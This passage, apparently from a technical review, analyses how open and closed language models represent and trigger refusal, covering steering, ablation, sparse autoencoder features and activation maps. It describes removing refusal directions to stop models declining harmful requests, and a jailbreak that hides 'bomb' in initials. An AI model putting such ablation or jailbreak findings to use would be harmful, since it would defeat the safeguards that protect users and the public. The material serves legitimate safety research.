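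A cosine of 0.5 is compatible with a large shared part. Suppose each direction is the sum of a common component c and a component eᵢ of its own, where all of these are at right angles and the eᵢ have equal lengths. Then

cos(rᵢ, rⱼ) = ‖c‖² / (‖c‖² + ‖e‖²)

and a cosine of 0.5 means that the common component makes up half of each direction's squared length. One common component is too simple for Gemma, since it would make all the cosines equal. The real ones fall into two clusters, which match the content-policy and ill-posed groups.

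However, the common part may not represent refusal. Ten of the eleven sets take their harmless prompts from the same WildGuard pool, so their directions all subtract an estimate of the same average, which alone makes them more alike. The source of the other prompts also matters. CoCoNot supplied a safety set as well as the four ill-posed sets, and its safety direction is closer to two of the ill-posed directions (0.72 and 0.69) than to WildGuard's safety direction (0.66).

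Topic is another possible confound, as it was for harmfulness directions in different risk categories. The researchers labelled the prompts by topic and found many topics in each set. They also rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, computed new directions from them and added those to Gemma's activations. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities raised refusals citing inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two other rewrites did not have this kind of effect, and the remaining three shifted only 4 to 7 responses out of 50, which could be chance. So the kind of refusal can affect a direction when the topic is fixed, but only one of six tests shows this clearly.

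The XSTest direction is probably misnamed. According to the paper's appendix, it contrasts XSTest's 200 unsafe requests, which the model should decline, with harmless questions that only sound alarming. The two sets therefore differ in harm, which would explain why the direction falls in the content-policy cluster. A separate check gives a better estimate of the over-refusal direction by subtracting harmless requests that the model answered from harmless ones that it refused. This direction had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the usual refusal direction, which subtracts harmless requests that the model answered from harmful ones that it refused.

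This result is hard to reconcile with that of Zhao and colleagues, who found that in Llama and Qwen models, wrongly refused requests resembled refused harmful ones at the last template token. The over-refusal direction was less stable than the others, but the difference was too small to explain a cosine of 0.10. At this layer and token, the usual contrast seems to reflect harm more than refusal.

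### What adding a direction changes

The researchers then added each direction to the model's activations while it replied to 200 test prompts, half harmful and half harmless. Without steering, the model refused half of each. At the highest strength, each of the eleven directions made Gemma refuse at least 98 per cent of the harmful prompts and at least 88 per cent of the harmless ones. None of them made the model refuse more harmful prompts without also making it refuse many more harmless ones.

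The direction for incomplete requests is the main exception. It was weaker than the others in Llama and Qwen. An earlier version of the paper, which used Llama 3.1 8B, gives refusal rates of only 65 per cent for harmful prompts and 70 per cent for harmless ones. In Qwen, the direction could even reduce refusals. When the researchers added it while running the model on 25 harmful prompts that it normally refuses, 60 per cent of the replies were not refusals.

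The directions also differ at lower steering strengths. At a middle strength, the direction for crime made Gemma refuse all the harmless prompts, while the one for incomplete requests made it refuse 47 per cent. According to the appendix, the near-identical results appear only once the steering is strong enough. The results for weak steering are unreliable, because the table gives refusal rates of 20 to 29 per cent for harmless prompts at the lowest strength, well below the 50 per cent expected from the test set with no steering.

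A single readout would produce this pattern. Suppose the model refuses once the component along some line reaches θ, and a prompt starts at m. A unit vector whose cosine with that line is ρ then needs a strength of

α = (θ − m) / ρ

A direction with half the cosine needs twice the strength, but any direction with a positive cosine will cause refusal if the strength is high enough. Similar results at high strength are therefore weak evidence that the directions act in the same way, because they show only that each has some component along whatever triggers refusal.

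The directions have more distinct effects on the wording of refusals. The researchers had a language model classify the reasons given in steered refusals of harmful requests. In Gemma, the refusals always cited inability when the model was steered with the direction for requests beyond its abilities or the one for requests that treat it as a person. Asked how to steal money from an old lady, the steered model replied that it was a text-based AI without a body. With the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it did not understand. The content-policy directions mostly produced appeals to safety or ethics. Arditi and colleagues saw a similar appeal when their direction led a model to call explaining a machine learning algorithm unethical.

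This control over wording is weaker in Qwen and weaker still in Llama. In Llama, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person most often produced safety refusals (48 per cent), and the direction for requests beyond the model's abilities most often produced replies that treated the request as unclear (40 per cent).

### What removing a direction changes

Ablation shows much sharper differences between the directions. The researchers pooled refused prompts from all eleven sets, removed one direction at a time and measured the share of prompts the model stopped refusing. The table gives these percentages, which come from the paper's appendix.

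| Prompts used to compute the direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard safety set | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Crime set | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| XSTest set | 91.8 | 39.8 | 1.3 |
| Equal draws from all eleven sets, mean of five | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
| Equal draws from all eleven sets, best of five | 63.8 | 41.0 | 73.6 |
| Filtered draws from the sets, mean of five | 51.4 | 65.5 | 78.9 |
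| Filtered draws from the sets, best of five | 63.4 | 69.5 | 81.1 |
| Curated WildGuard prompts | 87.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 |

The paper's main table and appendix give different sources for the same three results. In the table, the safety direction flips 12.5, 14.1 and 1.8 per cent of refusals across three models, while one direction built from all eleven sets flips 87.1, 69.5 and 81.1 per cent. In the appendix, Qwen's 87.1 per cent comes from a direction computed only from WildGuard prompts, and the 69.5 and 81.1 per cent come from the best of five filtered mixtures. Plain mixtures of all eleven sets flip between 35 and 46 per cent on average, or between 27 and 43 per cent when the researchers used more prompts from each set.

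The curated direction and the other WildGuard direction both come entirely from WildGuard, but in Gemma the first flips 75.8 per cent of refusals and the second flips 1.8 per cent. The variety of refusals in the sample cannot explain this difference. The contrast in the main table therefore does not establish that a safety direction misses most kinds of refusal, or that a direction must cover all of them to work.

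The researchers selected prompts for the weak direction by the model's own behaviour and prompts for the curated direction by the dataset's refusal labels. They do not explain in the appendix why this difference should matter so much. Chance in the choice of prompts may contribute, since five plain mixtures built in the same way in Qwen 7B ranged from 16.8 to 63.8 per cent. Chance is an unlikely explanation in Gemma, though, where repeated draws from WildGuard gave almost parallel directions.

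The same point helps explain an apparent contradiction in the paper, which also states that removing a safety direction makes safety refusals collapse. In a separate appendix test of this removal, Gemma refused none of the prompts about hate speech, crime or inappropriate topics, and at most 15 per cent in any other content-policy set. The WildGuard direction in the table could not have produced this result, because it flips only 2.5 per cent of Gemma's content-policy refusals, while the curated direction flips 95.7 per cent. The two statements therefore seem to concern different safety directions, and the mix of prompts in the pool explains only a small part of the gap.

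Removing the right direction therefore still eliminates nearly all refusal of harmful requests, as Arditi and colleagues found in 2024. They tested removal only on harmful requests. Joad and colleagues compared their directions at a fixed layer and token in each model, instead of choosing the best layer and token for each direction. A low figure in their table may mean that a contrast gave a poor direction at that layer and token, so it does not show that the model has no good one.

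Llama's figures need more caution because, according to the caption of its appendix table, the test pool contained prompts that a Qwen model refused, not ones that Llama refused. Every direction "flips" at least 24 per cent of the ill-posed prompts in Llama, perhaps because Llama would have answered some of them anyway.

### One component or several

Adding and removing directions can give such different results even if all refusals share one readout. By the arithmetic given for refusal cones, ablating a direction whose cosine with the readout is 0.5 removes only a quarter of the signal, but adding that direction at twice the strength still causes refusal. Most of the eleven directions could therefore be poor estimates of a single direction, close enough to it that adding them causes refusal but too far from it for ablating them to stop refusal.

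Direct evidence also supports a shared component. The curated direction comes from safety prompts alone, yet removing it also stops 75.7 per cent of Qwen 7B's refusals of ill-posed requests. The component is also shared across languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that removing a direction computed from English prompts greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in 14 languages, although in Yoruba the models already answered most of them.

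In Gemma, however, removing the curated direction stops only 25.0 per cent of the ill-posed refusals, compared with 95.7 per cent of the content-policy ones, so something else must sustain the rest. In the smaller Qwen 1.8B, each of two directions mainly affects a different kind of refusal. Removing the crime direction flipped 83.7 per cent of content-policy refusals and 44.4 per cent of ill-posed ones, while removing the direction for requests with no determinate answer flipped 15.1 and 51.1 per cent. A single readout that ignored everything else about a request would not produce this reversal. This is good evidence that the signal has several components, but it does not prove that there are separate mechanisms, because the toy model for refusal cones showed that one readout can still produce selective effects if the requests also differ in a second coordinate.

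The researchers scored refusals with a classifier that may exaggerate the split. It agreed with human annotators on 96.3 per cent of the replies on which the annotators agreed among themselves, but on disputed replies it sometimes counted a request for clarification as a refusal. It did this when a model, asked where to take a friend for dinner, replied by asking what food the friend liked. Even a model that never refused would need to ask for missing details. Some of Gemma's surviving refusals may be requests for clarification, and reading the replies would show how many.

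### A core of features and a tail

Joad and colleagues looked for the shared component with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ zⱼdⱼ

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j, zⱼ is how strongly the feature is active, and b is a constant. Most of the zⱼ are zero for any one activation. A difference-in-means can mix many features, and an SAE is one way to separate them.

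The researchers used public SAEs for three layers of Gemma, each with 16,384 features. They ranked the features for each set of prompts by how much more often they fired on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones:

Δⱼ = (share of refused prompts on which j fires) − (share of answered prompts on which j fires)

Averaging the directions of each set's top ten features gave a new steering vector for that set. At full strength, these vectors made Gemma refuse 71 to 100 per cent of harmful prompts and 65 to 100 per cent of harmless ones. Vectors built from random features had much weaker effects, which did not rise steadily with strength. This control shows that the refusals depend on which features are averaged.

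The results are less consistent in Llama, where the vectors did not act as a simple control for refusal. The researchers report that refusal rose steadily with vector strength, but in their table, refusals of harmful prompts fell from 97 to 77 per cent as they increased the strength of the vector for incomplete requests. With the crime vector at its highest strength, Llama refused 98 per cent of harmless prompts but only 59 per cent of harmful ones.

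To find out how much the kinds of refusal share, the researchers compared the top 1,000 features for each set. They describe a reusable core of features that appears in all eleven lists, plus a tail of features specific to a style or topic. The size of the core is uncertain. The latest version of the paper puts it at 878 to 893 features, depending on the layer, but its tables include pairs of lists that share only 731 to 787 features, and the core cannot be larger than the overlap between any two lists. An earlier version gave 421 to 591, which is within that limit.

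Lists this long could also overlap merely because of how ties are broken. Only a small part of an SAE's dictionary is active on any prompt, so with a few dozen prompts, fewer than 1,000 features may distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. The rest of each list would then be features with scores tied near zero, and the lists would share many of these if ties were broken in the same order. Overlap among the top ten or fifty features would be more convincing.

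GPT-4 labelled the leading features based on the prompts that activated them most. Features shared across sets included requests for harmful content, disinformation, and requests with missing input. Features particular to one set included ridicule and harassment, transcribing audio, and predicting exact future events. These labels depend on which prompts GPT-4 saw. It labelled one feature as missing input in the combined data, malware requests in the crime set, and requests to transcribe attached media in another set. The feature might respond to something all these prompts have in common, or the labels might mostly reflect which prompts were sampled.

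Finally, to link the features back to the directions, the researchers summed the refusal features for each prompt, weighted by their activity, and compared the sum with the difference-in-means direction for the same set. The average cosines were about 0.85 to 0.97. So a small group of features can rebuild each direction, and if the groups overlap but have different weights, the directions will be partly alike, as they are in Gemma. The high cosines are not very surprising, though, because the researchers had picked the features for separating the same two kinds of prompt. A stricter test would be to rebuild the direction for one kind of refusal from the core features alone.

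*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* used a sparse autoencoder to break down Qwen3-1.7B's direction for refusing questions beyond its knowledge, and found mostly stylistic features, such as hedging, official language, polite phrasing and apology. Only one of these features produces the opening word that accounts for the measured causal effect. This fits the finding that directions control wording, but it also means the causal test provides little evidence about what the other features do.

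### Features for harm and features for refusal

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAEs to study how harm and refusal are connected in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they started with the features closest to the refusal direction and kept the 20 that most affected the first token of the reply. Seven features in Gemma and 10 in Llama appeared in every category, while others appeared in only some.

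Suppressing the common features made the models answer many more harmful requests than suppressing the specific ones did, even when the specific features came from the category being tested. In Llama, suppressing the specific features alone hardly reduced refusal. The researchers therefore call the common features refusal features and the specific ones harm features.

They then tested whether the second group drives the first. If A is the activity of the refusal features at the end of the prompt, the suppression rate is

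(A before − A after) / A before

Suppressing the harm features gave a rate of 0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama, compared with 0.05 and 0.19 when suppressing a random group of features a hundred times larger. The harm features therefore lie upstream of the refusal features, as the two-stage account of harm and refusal predicts.

The method does not fully justify the features' names. A feature that responded to any harmful request would appear in all seven categories and so count as a refusal feature. The researchers separated general features from category-specific ones, and the general ones could include features that represent a judgment of harm. They also searched only among features aligned with the refusal direction, so they would have missed any mechanism of refusal that does not involve that direction.

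Jailbreaks help somewhat with the naming problem. Yeo and colleagues compared disguised harmful requests that the models answered with plain versions that they refused. The disguise reduced the refusal features by 40 per cent and the harm features by 10 per cent in Llama, and by 73 and 49 per cent in Gemma. In Llama, the disguise clearly affected refusal features more than harm features. Zhao and colleagues found a similar split between harmfulness and refusal scores for some jailbreaks. In Gemma, the disguise seems to hide part of the harm as well. The comparison covers one small Gemma and one Llama, so the difference could be due to size rather than family.

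A model may have refusal features that are not active in normal operation. Joad and colleagues cite *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025), in which Prakash, Yeo and colleagues set chosen SAE features to zero and observed the effect on refusal. Some refusal features stayed dormant until the researchers suppressed earlier ones. Like attention heads that take over from disabled ones, these backup features make it hard to attribute surviving refusals, such as those in Gemma, to a mechanism that was already running.

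### Two refusal circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The models discussed so far have public weights. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced refusals in a closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers made of 30 million sparse features, then graphed which features influenced which others on a given prompt. Because the replacement is imperfect, they treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

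One prompt asked for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Claude refused, though it would advertise either product alone. The researchers found that features for particular dangers generally feed into features for harmful requests, which feed into features that produce the refusal. The danger features are mostly active on ordinary text, while the harmful-request features are mostly active in conversations with an assistant. SAE dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. The researchers suggest that a model learns about many separate harms in pretraining and that fine-tuning then connects them to a general signal.

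One jailbreak shows that refusal depends on features for harmful requests. When a user hid the word "bomb" in the initials of a phrase, Claude spelled it out letter by letter without first representing the whole word, and began to comply. The features for harmful requests became active only after Claude had written about making a bomb, and it stopped complying at the next sentence.

Across 200 harmful prompts, several dozen features consistently influenced Claude's refusals, and their output directions fell into several loose groups. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign of something more complicated than one linear classifier, and they see it as consistent with refusal cones. However, these groups do not establish how many decisions the model makes, because many features can contribute to a single sum.

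Declining for lack of knowledge works differently in Claude. When asked which sport Michael Batkin (an obscure or invented name) plays, Claude apologises that it cannot find a record of him. This reply comes from what the researchers call "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user talks to the assistant. A question about Michael Jordan activates features for familiar people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features. When the researchers activated these suppressing features for Batkin, Claude named a sport more or less at random. The account is incomplete, because activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan. Many of the interventions also needed unusually large changes.

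The circuit for harmful requests therefore turns refusal on when it detects danger, whereas the circuit for refusals from ignorance leaves refusal on unless it detects evidence of knowledge. Removing a harm signal should leave refusals from ignorance mostly in place, even if both kinds begin with the same apology. Gemma's refusals of ill-posed requests might survive for a similar reason, but nobody has traced them this way, and many of them concern missing details or abilities rather than missing facts.

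Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as existence proofs. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. But the order they report for harm, from specific danger to general harm to refusal, matches what Yeo and colleagues found in Gemma and Llama with a different method. None of the SAE studies of open models described here tests whether refusal from ignorance is also the default in those models.

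## How refusal activations are arranged in each model family

Tracing how features cause a refusal takes a lot of work, and researchers have done it for only a few models. Recording activations and describing how they are arranged is much easier, so a single study can cover several families. Such studies can show where in a network two kinds of prompt produce different activations, but not what makes a model refuse.

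### Maps of six small models

Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, compared activations on harmful and harmless instructions in two models each from Meta's Llama 3.2, Alibaba's Qwen2, and the BigScience research collaboration's Bloom. The largest model has about 3 billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream at the prompt's last token in every layer, then used three methods to plot each activation as a point on a simple map.

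Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. A PCA map is a flat projection onto the first few of these directions. t-SNE and UMAP can bend and stretch the space. t-SNE converts distances into probabilities that two activations are neighbours and arranges the points to preserve those probabilities. UMAP links each activation to its nearest neighbours and lays out the resulting network in fewer dimensions.

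To measure how well a map separates the two groups, the researchers rescaled each coordinate to the same spread and calculated

GDV = (1/√D) · [ (d(harmful) + d(harmless))/2 − d(harmful, harmless) ]

Here D is the number of dimensions in the map, d(harmful) and d(harmless) are the average distances between points within each group, and d(harmful, harmless) is the average distance between points in different groups. The score is 0 when the groups overlap completely and about −1 when they form two tight, distant clusters. The table gives the best score for each model and method and the layer where it occurred.

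| Model | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.45 (12 of 16) | −0.62 (9 of 16) | −0.69 (16 of 16) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.51 (24 of 28) | −0.60 (11 of 28) | −0.80 (15 of 28) |
| Qwen2 0.5B | −0.46 (1 of 24) | −0.73 (5 of 24) | −0.87 (5 of 24) |
| Qwen2 1.5B | −0.44 (4 of 28) | −0.71 (2 of 28) | −0.89 (18 of 28) |
| Bloom 560M | −0.41 (5 of 24) | −0.60 (23 of 24) | −0.65 (22 of 24) |
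| Bloom 3B | −0.40 (6 of 30) | −0.63 (28 of 30) | −0.66 (25 of 30) |

t-SNE and UMAP scored better than PCA in every model, and some UMAP maps split the harmful instructions into smaller clusters. Hildebrandt and colleagues concluded that refusal is nonlinear and multidimensional, and that it depends on the model's architecture.

The scores do not support the first part of this conclusion, because the measure favours t-SNE and UMAP. Because PCA coordinates are uncorrelated, if the first coordinate of a two-dimensional map like those the researchers plotted separates the groups perfectly, the second cannot separate them at all. The rescaling still gives the second coordinate as much spread as the first. If that spread is normal and equal in both groups, the score is about −0.45, even though a straight line separates the groups perfectly. The six PCA scores lie between −0.40 and −0.51, so they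 are not evidence that a straight line separates the groups poorly.

In a t-SNE or UMAP map, both coordinates can separate the groups, so two tight clusters in opposite corners score close to −1. Rotating the map by 45 degrees, so that the clusters lie side by side, would bring the score back to about −0.45. These methods also preserve neighbours better than long distances, so the gap between two clusters on the map may not match the gap between the activations. A better test of nonlinearity would compare a linear and a nonlinear classifier on the full activations, using prompts not used to train either one.

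### Early, middle and late separation

The evidence for differences between families comes mainly from PCA. In Qwen2, harmful and harmless instructions were best separated in the first few layers, and the harmful ones formed a compact cluster in later layers. In Llama, the two groups were mixed at first and separated gradually. The 3B model ended with a compact harmful cluster and widely spread harmless points, while the 1B model remained more mixed. In Bloom, the instructions were split almost in two from the first layer. The separation was clearest around the fifth or sixth layer, then gradually decreased.

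The other two methods, t-SNE and UMAP, often give different best layers. With both, Bloom separates the groups best near the end of the network, and Llama 3.2 3B does so near the middle. Only the smaller Qwen2 model separates them best at an early layer with all three methods. Late separation isn't consistent across Llama models either, since Zhao and colleagues found clustering by refusal in early layers of Llama 3 but only in later layers of Llama 2.

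A more basic problem is that the researchers compared harmful with harmless instructions without reporting how often the models refused them. Their maps therefore reflect harm, or the wording that goes with it, at least as much as refusal. This matters most for Qwen2 0.5B, where PCA separated the groups best after the first layer's attention step. At that depth, the last token has received information about the request only once, so the map more likely reflects the request's vocabulary than a decision to refuse. It is also unclear whether the Bloom models had learned to refuse, because the study describes them as instruction-tuned but its results table uses the names of BigScience's base models.

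### Why one direction can control a curved arrangement

One direction could control refusal even if a map did show refused requests on a curve or in several clusters. Suppose again that a toy model refuses whenever the first of two coordinates exceeds 3. Harmful requests on three topics form clusters at (4,−3), (5,0) and (4,3), which lie on an arc that spans both dimensions, and harmless requests lie at (1,0). The difference-in-means vector is about (3.33, 0). Ablating its direction sets the first coordinate to zero for all three topics, so the model answers every request. Adding the vector to a harmless activation gives (4.33, 0), which the model refuses.

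The arrangement is curved because activations carry information about topic as well as harm, while the model's decision doesn't depend on topic. A simple arrangement can mislead in the opposite way, by hiding a factor that the decision depends on. The earlier toy model refuses only when two coordinates both exceed 1, but the prompts formed two simple groups because the second coordinate never varied.

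### How many dimensions the activations fill

The participation ratio gives a number for how many dimensions a set of activations effectively fills. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, then

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If activations vary in three dimensions with variances of 4, 1 and 1, the effective number of dimensions is 6²/(16 + 1 + 1) = 2. This is less than 3 because one dimension accounts for most of the variance. Three equal variances would give 3, and a single non-zero variance would give 1.

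Reblitz-Richardson measured this ratio at a template token just before the reply and reported 14.7 for OLMo-3 7B, 8.6 for Qwen2.5 7B, 10.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and 12.8 for GPT-OSS-20B. The paper's main text reports ratios above 33 for the first three models at content tokens, which belong to the text itself. The appendix also gives standardised ratios, which divide each coordinate by its standard deviation so that a few very large ones do not dominate.

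| Model | Before the reply | Before the reply, standardised | Last content token | Average over content tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 62.8 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.6 | 13.5 | 42.4 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 14.2 | 97.3 | 26.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.4 | 12.8 | no figure | no figure |

The 12.8 for GPT-OSS is a standardised value, while the other three headline figures are raw. On either scale, OLMo-3 has the highest ratio and the other three are fairly close together.

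The content figures may not be on the same scale as the raw ones. In Llama, one coordinate holds 32 per cent of the variance at content tokens, which would limit the raw ratio there to 1/0.32², or about 9.8. The reported ratio of 97.3 must therefore come from standardised activations or a different sample. The standardised ratio before the reply is 14.2, so the narrowing in Llama does not depend on the choice of scale.

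The narrowing also doesn't come from a few large coordinates. Reblitz-Richardson tested this by shuffling each coordinate's values independently across the texts, which keeps every coordinate's variance but removes the correlations between them. The real ratios were 4 to 8 per cent of the shuffled ones, so the coordinates at this token vary together.

In all four models, the activations are therefore narrow at the point where the reply begins, but this is a property of the token position rather than of refusal. The template token there is the same for every prompt, so its activations should vary less than those of content tokens, which are different words. A model that never refused anything would probably show the same narrowing.

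A ratio of about 10 does not mean that there are ten refusal mechanisms, because the same activations also carry information about topic, language and the form of the coming reply. The ratio can also miss a mechanism. If we add a fourth direction with a variance of 0.01 to the example above, the ratio rises only from 2 to about 2.007, even if that direction alone controls refusal. This could happen in real models, since Reblitz-Richardson found that the variance along OLMo-3's refusal direction was lower than along at least 90% of comparable random directions. OLMo-3 and Llama 3.1 share this low variance, even though causal tests suggest that refusal depends on different information in each.

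The ratio is more useful for interpreting cosines. If two unrelated directions are drawn with the same covariance as the activations, their typical cosine is about

1/√PR

which is 0.26 for OLMo-3, 0.34 for Qwen2.5 and 0.31 for Llama 3.1. The figure of 0.016 given earlier for Llama 2 is so much lower because it assumes equal variance in every direction. Moderate cosines between directions measured at a template token are therefore weaker evidence of a shared component than they appear. This may apply to the cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between Gemma's directions for different kinds of refusal, although Gemma was not one of the four models.

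The same baseline weakens one of Reblitz-Richardson's own conclusions. At the token before the reply, the cosine between the refusal direction and a direction for approving or disapproving moral verdicts was 0.10 in OLMo-3 and 0.08 in Llama 3.1. He interprets these low values as active separation between refusing and judging. But unrelated directions in such a narrow space would often have cosines that small, so the result shows only that no overlap was detectable. The cosine of 0.32 in Qwen2.5 is also within the range expected by chance.

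### Declining questions about recent events

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* comes closer to describing refusal itself, because it compares questions that a model declined with questions that it answered wrongly. The researcher asked three models 784 factual questions, 488 of them about events after the models' training data ended. The researcher then used a linear probe to predict, from the activation at the last prompt token, whether a model would decline or answer wrongly, and compared the probe with classifiers that had only the question.

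| Model | Post-cutoff failures that it declined to answer | Best layer for the probe | Probe accuracy | Best question-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.4% | 28 of 28 | 89.4% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.2% | 19 of 26 | 83.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 28 of 28 | 95.8% | 93.6% |

In the second column, a failure is any post-cutoff question that the model did not answer correctly. The probe is most accurate in Llama, but its advantage over the question-only classifier is smallest there and no larger than the variation between test runs. Llama declined so often that there were few wrong answers to distinguish. On balanced samples from two other question sets, Llama's refusal probe beat the question-only classifiers by 18 and 25 points. Hildebrandt and colleagues made no such comparison, and a classifier that used only the wording could probably separate many of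 their harmful instructions from the harmless ones.

How often a model declines seems to depend more on its training than on its size. On one of the other question sets, Llama 3.2 3B declined 62.9 per cent, Qwen3-1.7B declined 1.7 per cent, and the larger Qwen3-4B declined 1.6 per cent. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes a training stage that teaches the model to decline questions it would confidently get wrong, while the Qwen3 and Gemma reports describe nothing similar. That stage could plausibly explain Llama's higher rate, but the families differ in many other ways too.

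Accuracy peaks in late layers in all three models, though in Qwen3 it is about as high anywhere from layer 16 onwards. In Qwen2, by contrast, harmful and harmless instructions separate in early layers. The two results are compatible if early layers reflect what a request is about and late layers reflect how the reply will begin, but the results come from different generations of Qwen and involve different kinds of refusal.

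### Reading refusal and causing it

The layer or direction that best reveals refusal need not be the one that best controls it. For a direction w, the separation between declined and wrongly answered questions is

wᵀ(μ(declined) − μ(wrong)) / √(wᵀΣw)

where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each group. If the model's tendency to open with a refusal rises along some direction u, adding α times w changes that tendency by roughly α·uᵀw. The first formula does not contain u, so a direction can separate the groups well but have little effect on the reply.

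In Qwen3-1.7B, for example, the researcher fitted one probe to the final activations before the model rescales them for output and another to the rescaled activations. The probes were almost equally accurate, at 88.9 and 89.4 per cent. But when the researcher added each probe's direction to the activations before rescaling, at about nine-tenths of the activation's length, the first direction turned 41 per cent of wrong answers into replies that opened like refusals, and the second turned 92 per cent.

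The direction of a single sparse-autoencoder feature showed a similar mismatch. It separated the groups slightly less well than the better probe. But when added at about three-tenths of the activation's length, it produced refusal openings in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 35 per cent for the probe. A direction optimised to produce those opening words reached 100 per cent.

Pushing the activations along the probe direction turned only about 30 per cent of the wrong answers into complete refusals, and forcing the reply to begin with "As" had about the same effect without changing the activations. In Gemma, a push of similar relative size turned 40 per cent of wrong answers into complete refusals, compared with 3 to 20 per cent for random directions. The Llama test was inconclusive because it had only 12 wrong answers and the strongest pushes were about eight times as long as the activations.

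## The same interventions compared across model families

A direction can predict refusal well and still control it poorly, so comparing how model families refuse requires interventions. Reblitz-Richardson intervened on OLMo-3 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. He preregistered his hypotheses and decision rules before running the main measurements, and he logged later changes. But he is the only author, and he leaves replication by other groups to future work.

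His main question is what information in a request makes a model more likely to refuse. Ablating a direction could stop two models from refusing even if their refusal mechanisms differ. One might respond only to signs of harm, and the other to a broader distinction between right and wrong.

### Swapping part of one request into another

Interchange patching copies part of a model's activation on one prompt into its run on a matched prompt to see what changes. Reblitz-Richardson wrote pairs of requests with similar wording but opposite intent. In an illustrative pair, one user wants help embezzling money from an employer and the other wants help managing the employer's money honestly.

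Let x be the activation for one request and x* the activation at the same place for its partner. A full swap replaces x with x*. A restricted swap changes only the part that lies along k chosen directions:

x′ = x + Pₖ(x* − x)

Here Pₖ keeps the part of a vector that lies along those k directions and drops the rest. The experimenter records how far each swap moves the component along the refusal direction, then computes the transfer:

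R(k) = (change after the restricted swap) / (change after the full swap)

A transfer of 1 means the k directions reproduce the whole effect of the swap, and 0 means they reproduce none of it.

The k directions come from what Reblitz-Richardson calls the moral subspace. To find it, he paired texts with moral content with neutral ones, drawing on short stories, fables and statements about everyday conduct, and took the directions that capture most of the difference between them. In a rank sweep, he repeated the restricted swap with 1, 3, 8 and 16 of these directions. He also measured the transfer for moral judgment, using the direction that separates approving from disapproving verdicts. If refusal depended on moral content as broadly as judgment does, the two transfers should rise together as directions are added.

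### The rank sweep in OLMo-3

In OLMo-3 they did not. Reblitz-Richardson began with 23 pairs and later added 19.

| Moral directions swapped | Refusal, all 42 pairs (95% interval) | Refusal, first 23 pairs | Refusal, 19 new pairs | Moral judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
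| 16 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.66 |

Random directions transferred almost nothing. Swapping only the harmfulness direction gave a refusal transfer of 0.33, close to the level at which the moral directions stopped increasing transfer. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on perceived harm, not on most of the moral content that the model uses for judgment.

The evidence that refusal levels off is stronger than the evidence that it differs from judgment. On a related measure, the gap between the two transfers was 0.21, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. He had calculated in advance that he would need about 140 pairs to resolve this gap. He relies instead on the interval for refusal at 16 directions, which has an upper bound of 0.41, well below judgment's 0.66. But the 0.66 is also an estimate with some error, and he gives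 no interval for it.

The two curves also seem to come from different pairs, so part of the gap could be due to the prompts. According to the appendix, he measured the judgment figures on a separate set of pairs common to all three analyses, which is why they are the same for the 23, the 19 and the 42 pairs.

Harm does not explain most of the effect either. Swapping the harmfulness direction alone reproduces a third of the full swap's effect on refusal, and swapping the 16 moral directions reproduces a quarter. Most of what moves the refusal component in OLMo-3 lies outside both. It could be the kind of action the user requests, the topic, or wording that differs within a pair. The sweep supports the claim that OLMo-3's refusal makes little use of general moral content, but "refusal reads harm" describes only the part of the effect he identified.

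These figures also measure movement along a direction, not whether the model refused. OLMo-3 rarely refuses this kind of request. When Reblitz-Richardson wrote the same task at five levels of harmful intent, the model refused about 17 per cent of the requests at the most harmful level. A swap that moves the refusal component in such a model may leave nearly all its replies unchanged.

### The same test in the other models

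The table compares the transfers. Where Reblitz-Richardson reports several sets of moral directions, it uses the largest. He tested OLMo-3 at two depths. Qwen's judgment figure is calculated from the gap he reports.

| Model | Refusal | Moral judgment | Refusal, harmfulness direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B, layer 16 of 32 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-3 7B, layer 12 of 32 | 0.43 | 0.53 | no figure |
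| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 12 of 32 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.38 |

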